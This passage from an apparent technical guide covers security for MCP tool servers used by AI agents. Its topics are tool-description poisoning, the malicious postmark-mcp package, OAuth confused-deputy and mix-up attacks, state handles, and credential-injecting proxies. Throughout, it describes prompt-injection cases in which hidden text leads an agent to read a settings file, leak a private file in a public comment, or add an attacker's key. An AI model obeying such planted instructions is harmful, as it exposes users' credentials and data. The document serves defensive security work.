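Explicit consent at installation would have helped only a little. If the host displays the exact command before running it, the user learns that a program is about to start on their machine and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar source. But the command doesn't show what the code does, and if it doesn't specify a version number, the user may approve version 1.0.15 and later run 1.0.16.

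A sandbox gives more protection because it works whether or not anyone has spotted the attack. A word counter that can't open the user's files or use the network can't steal saved keys by itself. But a sandbox must allow whatever the server needs to do its job. A tool server that sends email needs the text of each message and a connection to the mail service, and with only that access a malicious one can secretly add a recipient. If the mail service sends the extra copy, blocking every other network destination won't stop it.

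Sandboxing a server also doesn't affect the descriptions it sends to the model. The sandboxed word counter could still get the settings file by having the model fetch it from the code server. Shaikh and Montaruli make the same criticism of smolagents, a framework that can run code in a sandbox but passes descriptions to the model unchecked. In their tests, smolagents had the highest attack rate of any framework, 34.4%.

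### What pinning, signing and scanning prove

#### Pinning and review

A host pins a tool description by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text and schema that the user approved. If the hash changes, the host refuses the tool or asks for approval again. A matching hash shows only that the text and schema haven't changed, so pinning doesn't catch a hidden instruction that the user missed when approving them.

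Pinning a tool's description also doesn't stop the code behind it from changing. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several other things that can change after a review, including the server's code, its dependencies and the address it runs at. A host that pinned the descriptions of `postmark-mcp` might not have noticed the malicious code in version 1.0.16. Pinning the package version would have kept that code out until the user upgraded, although it also delays security fixes. The user can't pin the code of a remote server.

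Shaikh and Montaruli also reported the lack of such checks to software makers, who rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks tested, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server specified it. The maintainers' answer is consistent with the protocol, which makes the host responsible for security. But many hosts are built on these frameworks, and a developer who assumes that the framework checks descriptions will leave them unchecked.

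#### Signing

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension in which a certificate authority, perhaps run by a vendor such as Anthropic or JetBrains, certifies a server's identity and the protocol features it may use. Every message would include a code computed with a secret key, so the recipient can check that the message came from that server and wasn't altered. A timestamp and a number used only once would prevent an attacker from reusing an old message.

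A signature on the word counter's description would prove that its author wrote it, including the rule about the settings file. Signatures can help when the attacker is an impostor. Under the proposal, operators of commercial servers would have to prove that they own their domain, so a host that required a certificate for Postmark's domain could have rejected `postmark-mcp`. However, an open-source server could qualify through its author's account on a package registry, and the author of `postmark-mcp` evidently had one.

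In the experiments, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added about 8 milliseconds per message. The reduction can't be attributed to signatures alone, because the extension also labels prompts that come from servers and restricts the flow of data between servers. Maloyan and Namiot don't report the effect of the signatures separately.

The restriction on data flow also prevents agents from completing some tasks. When agents couldn't pass data between servers at all, cross-server attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time, but the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without restrictions. When the user was asked before each transfer, agents completed 87.4% of their tasks, but 31.7% of the attacks succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot say AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet they report that 8.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded against it, the same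 as under the complete ban. They also assume that users read the prompts carefully, which Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives reason to doubt.

#### Registries

A registry listing proves that someone submitted a server and that it passed whatever checks the registry applies. The check results can quickly go out of date. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, confirmed 464 servers in one scan in July 2026, and 193 of them were missing from the next scan three days later. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that concentrating re-checks on servers whose descriptions have changed before misses some descriptions that need another look. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and periodically re-checking the whole registry.

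#### Scanners

A clean scan shows only that a description lacks the patterns the scanner looks for. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. Those it missed included rules phrased as company policy, instructions in other languages, and text that arrived in a tool's result after the scan. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they directed the model to another tool on the same server, which is normal in documentation. If malicious descriptions are rare, most alarms from such a scanner will be false.

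The same problem makes it hard to say how common tool poisoning is. *Exposed by Design* reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 of the 414 servers it audited (11%). It used a different scanner, which may have a different error rate, and a finding doesn't show that the server's author meant harm.

A defender can also use a trained model to watch the agent's interactions with its tools. Zhang and colleagues tested one such detector, MCIP, and the average attack rate fell from 40.4% to 28.7%. Agents also completed fewer user tasks, 48.9% instead of 56.5%, partly because blocking a suspicious argument can make a legitimate call fail.

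Finding a backdoor like the one in `postmark-mcp` requires evidence about the code. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) made malicious versions of eight open-source tools without changing their descriptions, and tried to distinguish them from eight harmless tools. They combined the descriptions with traces of the tools' requests to the operating system and the effects of trial runs, and classified 88% of the tools correctly. Reading the source code revealed more dangerous behaviour but also led them to block more harmless tools that had powerful functions. Sixteen tools are too few to predict how well this would work on a public registry. A trial run can also miss code that does harm only on a particular input.

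### Asana's data exposure

A server can expose its users' data without anyone attacking it. On May 1, 2025, Asana, a maker of project management software, released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data through AI applications. On June 4 the company discovered a bug in the server's code that could have shown one organization's data to MCP users at another. Asana told customers that the bug was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems", according to the security company UpGuard (2025).

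The affected information included task details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organization's data. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code, and notified customers on June 16. Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025).

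Pinning, signing and description scanning would not have revealed this bug. The server came from the company it claimed to come from, and nothing suggests that its tool descriptions were false. Choosing a model that resists prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the exposure either, because the server itself failed to keep organizations' data apart.

Customers had some influence over how much data they put at risk. Asana's MCP server was optional, and the exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items that the connected user had permission to access. A user who connected an account with access to one project therefore risked less than an administrator whose account had access to everything.

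## How does a server get permission to act for a user?

A remote server such as Asana's acts for many people, and each of them has to grant it access to their own data. MCP uses the OAuth standard for remote servers, which gives the server a token instead of the user's password. The token gives limited access and can expire. A program with the password could do everything the user can, and changing the password to stop it would also cut off every other program that relies on it.

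### The parties and the token

Suppose a photo-printing website needs to read someone's online album. In OAuth, the website is the client, the program requesting access. The album service is the resource server, which holds the data. The authorization server signs the user in, prompts them to allow or refuse access and, if they approve, issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to its requests.

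A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, such as `files:read`. Its audience, if it has one, is the resource server it is meant for. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

In the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) chapter, the MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the resource server. The authorization server may run alongside the MCP server or belong to another organization. Supporting any of this is optional. Local servers that use stdio should instead take their credentials from the environment in which the host starts them.

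### From a refused request to a token

Suppose the example coding assistant connects for the first time to an MCP server at `https://mcp.example.com`. A small company runs this server, and the code-hosting service belongs to someone else.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document, ideally with the scopes the client will need.
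2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, then fetches that server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for signing in and for obtaining tokens.
3. The client identifies itself. It may have registered in advance, or it can give a web address where its developer publishes its name and return addresses (a Client ID Metadata Document). An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a program register itself on the spot.
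4. The client generates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scopes and the MCP server's address.
5. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
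7. The client attaches the token to every later request, in an HTTP header.

The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of a method called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it for a token without the secret.

The model takes no part in these steps, and the token never has to enter its context. The specification also forbids clients from putting the token in the query part of a web address, which programs routinely log.

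### Why the server needs a second token

The token from this exchange, the MCP token, gives access only to `mcp.example.com`. To read issue 12, the MCP server also needs its service credential, in this case a service token from the code-hosting service's authorization server. It goes through OAuth again, this time as the client. The user approves its access on the code-hosting service's sign-in page, and the MCP server receives and stores the service token.

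| | MCP token | Service token |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The MCP client | The MCP server |
| Who issues it | The MCP server's authorization server | The code service's authorization server |
| Who accepts it | The MCP server | The code service |
| What a thief could do with it | Call the MCP server's tools as the user | Anything the token's scopes allow at the code service |

The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, in which the client obtains a service token and sends it to the MCP server, which forwards it unchanged. Passthrough could save a developer work, but MCP servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those valid for their own resources.

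Passthrough would undo much of the benefit of having a server. If the MCP server offers only `read_issue` but the forwarded token can also write, anyone who steals the token from the host can contact the code service directly and write. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns more generally that clients could bypass controls such as rate limits, request validation and monitoring. It also warns that the receiving service may log forwarded requests under an identity other than the MCP server's, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

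Keeping the tokens separate means the MCP server holds service tokens for all its users, so an attacker who breaks into it can reach many accounts. The user may also see two consent pages, one for the MCP server and one for the code service.

### Making a token useless elsewhere

A server can only reject tokens meant for other servers if each token identifies the server it is for. The client therefore sends the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter, defined in the internet standard RFC 8707, both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The authorization server sets that address as the token's audience, and the MCP server must reject any token with a different audience. The Model Context Protocol (2025) has required clients to send the parameter since its June 2025 revision.

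den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* explains the requirement with a customer who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a convincing page. The server behind such a page could name a real travel company's authorization server in its metadata. The customer would then see the company's genuine sign-in page and approve, and the client would send the resulting token to the impostor, which could use it at the real company. With the `resource` parameter, the client asks for a token for the impostor's address. The authorization server can refuse, or issue a token that the real company's servers will reject.

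This depends on the authorization server, which may not support the resource parameter. Clients have to send it anyway, and they can't easily tell whether it had any effect. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that the authorization server name the resource when it returns the token, so that the client can check the resource before using the token.

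### Approval for one client, access for another

Dynamic client registration suits MCP because a host may connect to a server that the host's developer has never heard of, but many companies' authorization servers don't support it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Fastmcp package* (2025) describes the usual workaround, as used in servers built with the FastMCP library that rely on Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so the MCP server acts as the authorization server for MCP clients and is itself a client of Entra ID.

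The protocol's guidance calls such a server an MCP proxy server. Many MCP clients register with the proxy, but they all appear to the outside service as one client, the proxy. This can result in what the advisory's title calls "Confused Deputy Account Takeover".

Suppose the proxy is registered with the code service as `mcp-proxy`. On Monday the user connects the coding assistant and approves `mcp-proxy` on the code service's consent page, and the code service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval. On Tuesday an attacker registers a new client with the proxy, whose return address is at `attacker.com`, and sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for that client. When the user clicks the link, the code service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code to the proxy. The proxy exchanges that code for a service token, generates an MCP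 code, and sends the browser to `attacker.com` with the MCP code. The attacker exchanges the MCP code for an MCP token and can now use the proxy's tools as the user.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and has the secret. The attack requires four conditions, all at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
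- The outside service remembers consent in a cookie.
- The proxy doesn't get consent for each MCP client before sending the user on.

The proxy's developer can always change the last condition. The guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and to show its own consent page for any client not on the list. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. On Tuesday, it would have shown the user an unfamiliar client and `attacker.com` as the address where the code would be sent.

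Small mistakes can undo this fix. If the proxy stores approval in a cookie, the cookie must record which client the user approved, or the proxy repeats the code service's error. The proxy must also wait until the user has approved before it sets the random value it later uses to identify the returning browser. If it sets the value earlier, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the approval page.

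The consent page protects the user less when the client runs on the user's machine. A Client ID Metadata Document proves control of a web domain, but it doesn't show which local program is listening at a `localhost` return address. A malicious program already on the machine can therefore present a well-known client's document, and the consent page will show that client's name. The only safeguards suggested in the guidance are extra warnings and a clearly displayed return address.

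### The changes of 2026

MCP's first version had no authorization framework. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the revisions since then: OAuth in March 2025, the `resource` parameter in June 2025, Client ID Metadata Documents in November 2025, and further changes in July 2026. Dhamsania warns that servers built in the first year probably rely on assumptions since dropped from the specification.

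The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic client registration in favour of metadata documents. Proxies will still need consent for each client, because a proxy that accepts a metadata document from any developer will also accept one from an attacker.

The revision also made six smaller changes to authorization, of which issuer validation matters most for security. It addresses the mix-up attack, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. Suppose the user adds a malicious MCP server that names an authorization server run by the attacker. The client opens the attacker's authorization server in the user's browser, and that server redirects the browser to an honest authorization server that the user already trusts. The user approves, and the honest server returns a code. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there for exchange, and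 the attacker redeems it at the honest server.

The earlier protections don't stop this attack, because the client sends the attacker the PKCE secret along with the code, and the attacker's server can alter the `resource` parameter before forwarding the request. Issuer validation does stop it, if the honest server identifies itself in an `iss` field when it returns the code. The client records which authorization server should respond before opening the browser, and rejects the response if `iss` differs from that record, even by a trailing slash.

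The specification only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`, though. If a server omits the field and hasn't announced support for it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a future version.

Another change ties a client's registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, the client has to register again. Clients that still use dynamic registration must now declare whether they are web or native applications. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, authorization servers often treated a desktop program as a website and rejected its `localhost` return address. The remaining changes clarify how clients find metadata and request refresh tokens and additional scopes.

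Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these rules are new to OAuth. They matter more in MCP because one client may deal with many servers, each with its own authorization server, and could mistake one authorization server for another.

### Identifiers that the model carries

Since the July 2026 revision removed sessions, servers that keep data between calls have relied on identifiers called state handles. In an example from *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, a `create_basket` tool returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model then includes that string in each `add_item` call.

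Alexander complained that nobody could say how long a session lasted. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, which would destroy a basket before the model could add anything to it. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch, so all their conversations shared a basket. Each session also provided only one of each resource, so an agent's subagents could not share a basket while using separate browsers. Handles allow this. Few developers had come to depend on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, and 2.5% stored application data under it.

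Handles end up in places that session IDs did not, such as chat logs, text that users copy and paste, and the prompts of subagents. The security guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each basket under the user's ID and the handle together, and taking the user's ID from the verified token.

This ownership check also protects against the planted handles that Kale warns about. An attacker might hide the handle of their own basket or shared document in an issue, hoping that the user's agent will write private data to it. A server that checks ownership will refuse the call because the user doesn't own the handle.

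Sessions need the same check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a software flaw database, describes a case where it was missing from MCP's official Python library. On affected servers that authenticated their callers, anyone who knew another client's session ID could bypass the separation between clients. The IDs were random, so an attacker first had to find one, for instance in a log. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording who created each session.

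*Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) includes working code for the recommended design. Each handle contains 128 random bits, expires, and is tied to the client ID from the verified token. The caller gets the same error whether a handle has expired, never existed or belongs to another client, so an attacker can't use the errors to learn which handles are real. The example has only one client, so it doesn't demonstrate separation between clients. A developer who copies it for an application with many users would have to record the user as well as the client, or all the application's users would count as one owner.

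### Should possession be enough?

In a classical capability system, anyone who holds a capability can use it, and the system doesn't check who the holder is. Hardy proposed this design as a remedy for the confused deputy problem. The ownership check instead follows the design of an access control list, which records who may use each object. Alexander compares handles to Google Doc IDs, which appear in web addresses and browser histories but give access only to people on the document's list.

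Miller and colleagues reject the common view that the two designs are formally equivalent, because it obscures the benefits of capabilities. One benefit appears when an agent delegates work, such as asking a subagent to add shoes to one basket. If holding a basket's string is enough to use it, the main agent passes on that string, and the subagent can use only that basket. With an ownership check, the subagent's requests also need the user's token, which works for every basket the user owns. If hidden text on a shop's page then causes the subagent to name a different basket, the server will accept the call because the user owns that basket too. The ownership check thus brings back the separation that Hardy blamed for the loss of the billing file, between naming an object and having authority over it.

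The argument for treating possession as permission assumes that the holder can keep a capability from strangers. A model can't be relied on to protect either a handle or an access token in its context. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a leaked handle, while revocation helps only after someone notices the leak.

The ownership check is the better default for a model because it still works after the handle leaks. It stops strangers from using the handle, but it doesn't stop a misled agent that acts with the user's own token.

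A host could get closer to both benefits by keeping the real handles itself and giving each subagent only short local names for the baskets it may use. The subagent would then have no real handles to leak and couldn't refer to any other basket. But the protocol doesn't mark handles, so a general-purpose host can't tell that a string like `bsk_a1b2c3` in a tool result is one it should replace. Alexander leaves a way of marking them to a later proposal.

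A server without authentication can check only the handle. Alexander advises giving the handle at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime, as with a password-reset link. The randomness prevents guessing, but anyone who sees the handle can use it until it expires.

### What a valid token leaves open

An MCP server can use a valid token to identify the user who delegated access, the client that received it and the scopes granted. All three were valid in the attack on GitHub's MCP server, and the security company Wallarm notes that nobody stole a credential.

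The server also can't easily detect such an attack, because it never receives the user's request. A call to read a private file looks the same whether it was prompted by the user or by a stranger's hidden paragraph.

Narrow scopes would reduce the harm, but a scope describes a kind of operation and often covers far more than one task. For example, `files:read` may cover every file in an account. The client also often lacks the information to choose scopes. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any, the client should request every scope in the server's published list, according to the specification. The reason given in the guidance is that a general-purpose client has too little information about each service to choose, and that the authorization server and the user can decide during consent. This works if the server publishes a minimal list, but the guidance lists publishing every possible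 scope as a common mistake and warns that users decline long lists.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server can return the scopes it requires, and the client prompts the user to approve a new token. The specification has the client request the new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it may need again and the user sees fewer consent pages. But an assistant that starts with read access and gains write access to post one comment still has write access when it goes back to reading issues, and a refresh token can extend that access for weeks without further approval from the user.

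## How can an agent use a credential it never sees?

For many services that don't support OAuth, the user creates an API key on the service's website and saves it where the agent's tools can find it. Unlike a typical OAuth access token, such a key often works until someone deletes it.

### Keys in files and environment variables

A local MCP server often gets its key from a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), and an agent with a shell may be able to read either. If the variable is in the agent's own environment, one command is enough to steal the key. In an example from ZenML, which makes tools for machine learning developers, the agent puts the value of `$WIKI_TOKEN` in a web address, and the token is recorded in the site's access log, where whoever runs the site can read it.

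Other programs and people may also have access to the key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that Claude Desktop on macOS kept its configuration in a file that every user and program on the machine could read. Some users typed keys into the chat for the model to pass to a server, and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs with the same open permissions. Malware, a cloud backup or a file-reading flaw in unrelated software could then expose the keys.

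A community-written server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other users could change on some systems. An attacker who replaced the token with one for their own account would receive whatever designs the victim saved next.

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) tried to measure how common such keys are. He works for Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents. He searched GitHub for code and settings typical of MCP servers, prioritized the results with the most stars, and downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 repositories. A language model then classified the credentials mentioned in each README.

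About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%, so up to 35% could in principle use OAuth, but a majority would still use static keys or tokens. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

These figures describe roughly 3,600 servers rather than the headline 5,200, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers. The survey relied on documentation instead of code, and Skverer doubts that the model reliably identified which servers needed a credential. The results are a year old, and the number of servers has been growing quickly.

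Trail of Bits recommends storing keys in the operating system's keychain, which encrypts them. Astrix released a wrapper that fetches the key from a vault, a central store for secrets, then starts the MCP server with the key in an environment variable. Both keep the key out of unencrypted files, but neither is designed to hide it from an agent that runs under the user's account. Such an agent may be able to request the key the same way the server does, or read it from the running server's environment.

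### Adding the key after the request has left

A credential-injecting proxy runs outside the agent's sandbox and adds the key to each request on its way to the service. The idea is older than AI agents. HashiCorp's *Credential management* describes a product that logs people in to remote machines with credentials they never see.

Docker's sandboxes are a well-documented example for agents. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and the proxy runs outside it on the user's computer. Suppose the invented coding assistant runs in such a sandbox, and the user has given Docker the token for the 40 repositories. According to Docker's *Manage credentials* and the company's description of the architecture, a request to read issue 12 goes through these steps:

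1. The agent's environment contains a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`, where a program would expect the token.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request to `https://api.github.com` with the placeholder in its authorization header. The sandbox's only route out leads to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the network rules allow this destination, and that the destination is one where the GitHub token belongs.
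4. The proxy decrypts the request.
5. The proxy fetches the real token from the computer's keychain and overwrites the authorization header with it.
6. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and forwards the request.
7. GitHub's response returns through the proxy to the agent.

The authorization header changes between steps 2 and 6:

```
Leaving the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
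Leaving the proxy:    Authorization: Bearer <the real token>
```

Step 4 needs preparation because HTTPS is designed to stop anyone between a program and a website from reading or changing their messages. A program checks that the site presents a certificate signed by an authority the program trusts. Docker therefore creates its own certificate authority and configures the sandbox to trust it, so the proxy can present a certificate for `api.github.com` that programs in the sandbox accept. A post on Docker's blog calls this "man-in-the-middle by design". The proxy can read everything the agent exchanges with the service, and a program that accepts only the service's own certificate won't work.

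The proxy forwards unencrypted HTTP requests without adding the real key, because anyone on the network path could read it.

### Which requests receive the key?

If the proxy adds the real key to a request for the wrong destination, it leaks the key. NVIDIA's OpenShell, another system for running agents in sandboxes, has become stricter about this during 2026.

OpenShell originally handled keys in two ways, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents*, a marketing page from March. The agent called language models through the local address `inference.local`, and a router outside the sandbox discarded any key the agent supplied and added the real one. Credentials for other services, such as GitHub, reached the agent as environment variables. The page also claimed that agent code never handles real keys, which could only be true if those variables held placeholders.

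By May, according to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, agents in OpenShell held placeholders, and the proxy replaced each one with the real key in outgoing requests. But OpenShell did not yet limit which destinations could receive which key, so a misled agent could have sent the placeholder for a GitHub token to any other site that the network rules allowed, and the proxy would have delivered the real token there.

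NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the current version of OpenShell closes this gap by tying each static key to particular addresses, ports and paths. The GitHub token works only for `api.github.com` and `github.com`. If the agent sends the placeholder to `uploads.example.com`, the proxy refuses the request, even when the network rules allow that site. It also refuses requests with unknown or expired placeholders.

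An add-on could also direct a credential to the wrong domain. Docker's users can install "kits", which set up an agent and declare the credentials it needs and the domains that should receive them. A malicious kit could request the GitHub token for its author's own domain. Docker therefore asks the user to approve the credentials and domains of any kit that it doesn't ship itself. If nobody can answer, as in an automated build, the sandbox starts without the credential. When a user does answer, they still have to notice that a domain doesn't belong to the service.

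#### Placeholders in the wrong part of a request

Services read keys from different parts of a request, so OpenShell's proxy replaces placeholders in headers and in the path and query parameters of a web address. It can also replace them in request bodies if the operator turns this on. Amazon's cloud services check a signature computed with the key, so the proxy signs those requests itself.

This flexibility can expose the credential. Suppose an operator turns on body replacement for the code-hosting service, and a misled agent posts a public comment that contains the placeholder. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token, and the service would publish it. Replacement in query parameters could also leak a key. If the agent searches for the placeholder and the service repeats the search text in its reply, the reply contains the real key. NVIDIA states that its proxy does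 not rewrite response content, so it would not remove the key.

Docker limits replacement more tightly. For a "custom secret", a key for a service that Docker has no built-in support for, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in headers chosen for that key, never in the body. The proxy leaves placeholders anywhere else unchanged, and they are useless to whoever receives them.

### A proxy on a separate machine

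Docker's proxy runs on the same computer as the agent's virtual machine. A company that runs many agents may prefer a single proxy on a separate machine. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, launched Agent Proxy for this purpose in July 2026. It has since deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of Agent Vault, which also intercepts agents' traffic. Existing Agent Proxy set-ups still work.

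The proxy has to identify which agent sent each request, or one agent could use another's keys. In Infisical's design, each agent has its own identity and sends a short-lived token for that identity with every request. The agent's identity allows the proxy to add certain keys to its traffic, but doesn't allow the agent to read them. The proxy reads the keys using a separate identity. If an agent has permission to read a key that the proxy is supposed to add, the launcher won't start the agent unless the operator overrides the check.

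A stolen agent token therefore can't fetch any keys. A thief who can connect to the proxy could still use the token to send requests to the same services as the agent, so Infisical advises operators to accept connections only from the machines that run agents.

Infisical's launcher sets environment variables that direct programs to the proxy, but programs can ignore them. A program that does so contacts the service directly without a key, and the service rejects the request. This protects the key just as well, but unlike Docker's arrangement, it doesn't limit where the agent can connect.

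Infisical also mentions similar designs at Anthropic, the browser company Browser Use, and the cloud providers Vercel and Cloudflare. The personal agent OpenClaw uses placeholders too. Its operator can choose which secrets to protect this way and which the agent can read.

### Environment, server or proxy

An MCP server can also keep a key away from the agent, so a developer has three places to put it.

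| | Agent's environment | MCP server | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the key? | Yes | Not if the server is out of its reach and keeps the key out of results | Not if the proxy is out of its reach and responses don't contain the key |
| What can a misled agent do? | Use the key for anything, or send it to someone else | Call the tools that the server offers | Send the service any request that the key and the proxy's rules allow |
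| What does it take to set up? | Almost nothing | Someone has to write a tool for each operation | Programs must use the proxy and trust its certificates |
| Who else handles the key? | Any program the agent runs | The server's author or operator | The proxy's operator |

A proxy's main advantage over an MCP server is that it works with existing software. A coding agent can use GitHub's command-line program `gh` or a package installer as usual, and nobody has to write a tool for each operation. The main disadvantage is that the agent can do anything the service allows with the proxy's key. An MCP server whose only tool is `read_issue` can't be made to delete a branch, even if its token would permit it.

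Some systems use both. Docker keeps credentials for MCP servers outside the sandbox as well, and a separate gateway on the user's computer uses them to connect to the servers. But local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with permissions on the user's computer, and Docker advises treating them as trusted. The virtual machine that confines the agent would not confine a malicious server like `postmark-mcp`.

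### What the proxy guarantees

An agent can't disclose a credential it never receives, even if something it reads tricks it into trying. This holds as long as the agent can't get a copy of the credential some other way, the agent can't tamper with the proxy or its stored credentials, the proxy sends the credential only to the right service, and the service doesn't return it to the agent.

#### Other copies

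Projects often keep keys for testing in a file named `.env`. Docker can give the agent a private copy of a repository so that it can't change the original, but it does this by letting the sandbox read the whole project folder, including files that Git is set to ignore. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that `.env` files remain readable and advises storing secrets elsewhere.

On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker saves its own keys in a file under the user's home directory. The command that starts a sandbox, `sbx run`, shares the current directory with the agent by default. A user who runs it from their home directory could therefore share the key file.

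#### Tampering

An agent in Docker's sandbox has full administrative control inside its virtual machine, but the proxy runs outside it. The user can have Docker fetch a key by running a command on the user's computer. If that command used a script in the project folder, a misled agent could rewrite the script, and it would run outside the sandbox the next time the proxy needed the key. Docker runs these commands from a fresh temporary directory and tells users to keep the scripts out of folders the agent can change.

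#### Responses

Services sometimes return secrets. An error message may repeat the request's headers, and an OAuth sign-in ends with a response that contains a token. Docker's proxy normally replaces OAuth tokens with placeholders before the response reaches the sandbox, although a kit can turn this off.

When the proxy inserts a custom secret, it also searches the response for the key, in its original form and in three common encodings, and masks any match. It rejects partial responses, which might otherwise let an agent request the key in pieces. Docker acknowledges that this filter can't catch everything. For example, a service might split the key across two fields, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections. The filter runs only for custom secrets, so it doesn't cover the built-in GitHub service.

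#### Outside evidence

Nearly all of these details come from the products' makers. *Docker Sandboxes*, an outside account based largely on reverse engineering and observation, also reports that real key values don't appear inside the sandbox and that the proxy adds them on the way out. But observing normal use doesn't show whether the protection would withstand an attack. A customer could test it further with a disposable key by searching the sandbox's files and environment for the key, sending the placeholder to an unapproved site, and calling an approved service that repeats request headers in its reply.

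### A misled agent can still use the token

Docker's proxy would not stop the theft in the invented case. The assistant sends two requests to `api.github.com`, one to fetch the private file and one to post the comment. The proxy adds the token to both because that destination is approved.

The proxy checks where a request is going and which key belongs there. Like an MCP server, it can't check whether the user wanted the request.

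The assistant therefore keeps the token's full authority over all 40 repositories. Docker's documentation suggests supplying the token with the command `gh auth token`, which reuses the token from the user's GitHub command-line program. This is convenient but gives the agent whatever access the user gave that program. A separate, narrower token would be safer. A proxy can also refuse certain operations if someone writes rules that tell them apart from others.

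Some tokens can also create new credentials. If the assistant's token allowed it to administer a repository, an attacker could use the hidden paragraph to ask the assistant to add the attacker's own access key. The attacker would then have lasting access without having seen the original token. Searching responses for the original token wouldn't reveal this, because the new key is a different secret.

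The same limit applies to SSH keys, which many developers use to upload code to a repository and to sign their changes. Docker forwards signature requests from the sandbox to a program on the user's computer, which holds the private key and returns only the signature. Forwarding is on by default, although kits in Docker's newest format have to request it. When it is on, any program in the sandbox can ask for a signature. A misled agent could sign a malicious change in the user's name without a copy of the key, so a user who doesn't need the feature should turn it off.

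### Short-lived tokens and revocation

The damage from a leaked key depends partly on how long the key works. OpenShell can keep the long-lived secret in a program outside the sandbox and use it to obtain temporary tokens from services that offer them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud. It adds only the temporary token to the agent's requests. A sample configuration limits each token to one hour and replaces it five minutes before it expires, so a token copied from an error message would work for at most an hour.

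A short token lifetime does little to stop a misled agent, because OpenShell keeps renewing the token while the agent works, and even five minutes is enough to copy a private file. It mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, while narrow permissions limit what a misled agent can do. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* recommends short-lived or low-scope credentials, but it is better to use credentials that are both where the service supports it.

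An operator who sees an agent misbehaving can withdraw its permission at the proxy without changing the key, so other agents and programs that use the key continue to work. Infisical's proxy re-checks permissions every 60 seconds by default and stops adding keys to an agent's requests once the agent has lost permission. If the key may have leaked, the operator also has to cancel it at the service and supply a new one, because a thief with a copy can contact the service directly.

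How quickly agents get the new key varies. NVIDIA says OpenShell takes about 5 seconds, and Infisical's proxy checks for it every 60 seconds. When Docker fetches a key from an outside store such as the password manager 1Password, it keeps the key for 55 minutes by default, so agents could keep using a cancelled key for that long. Users can shorten this period or have Docker fetch the key for every request.

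### The proxy as a target

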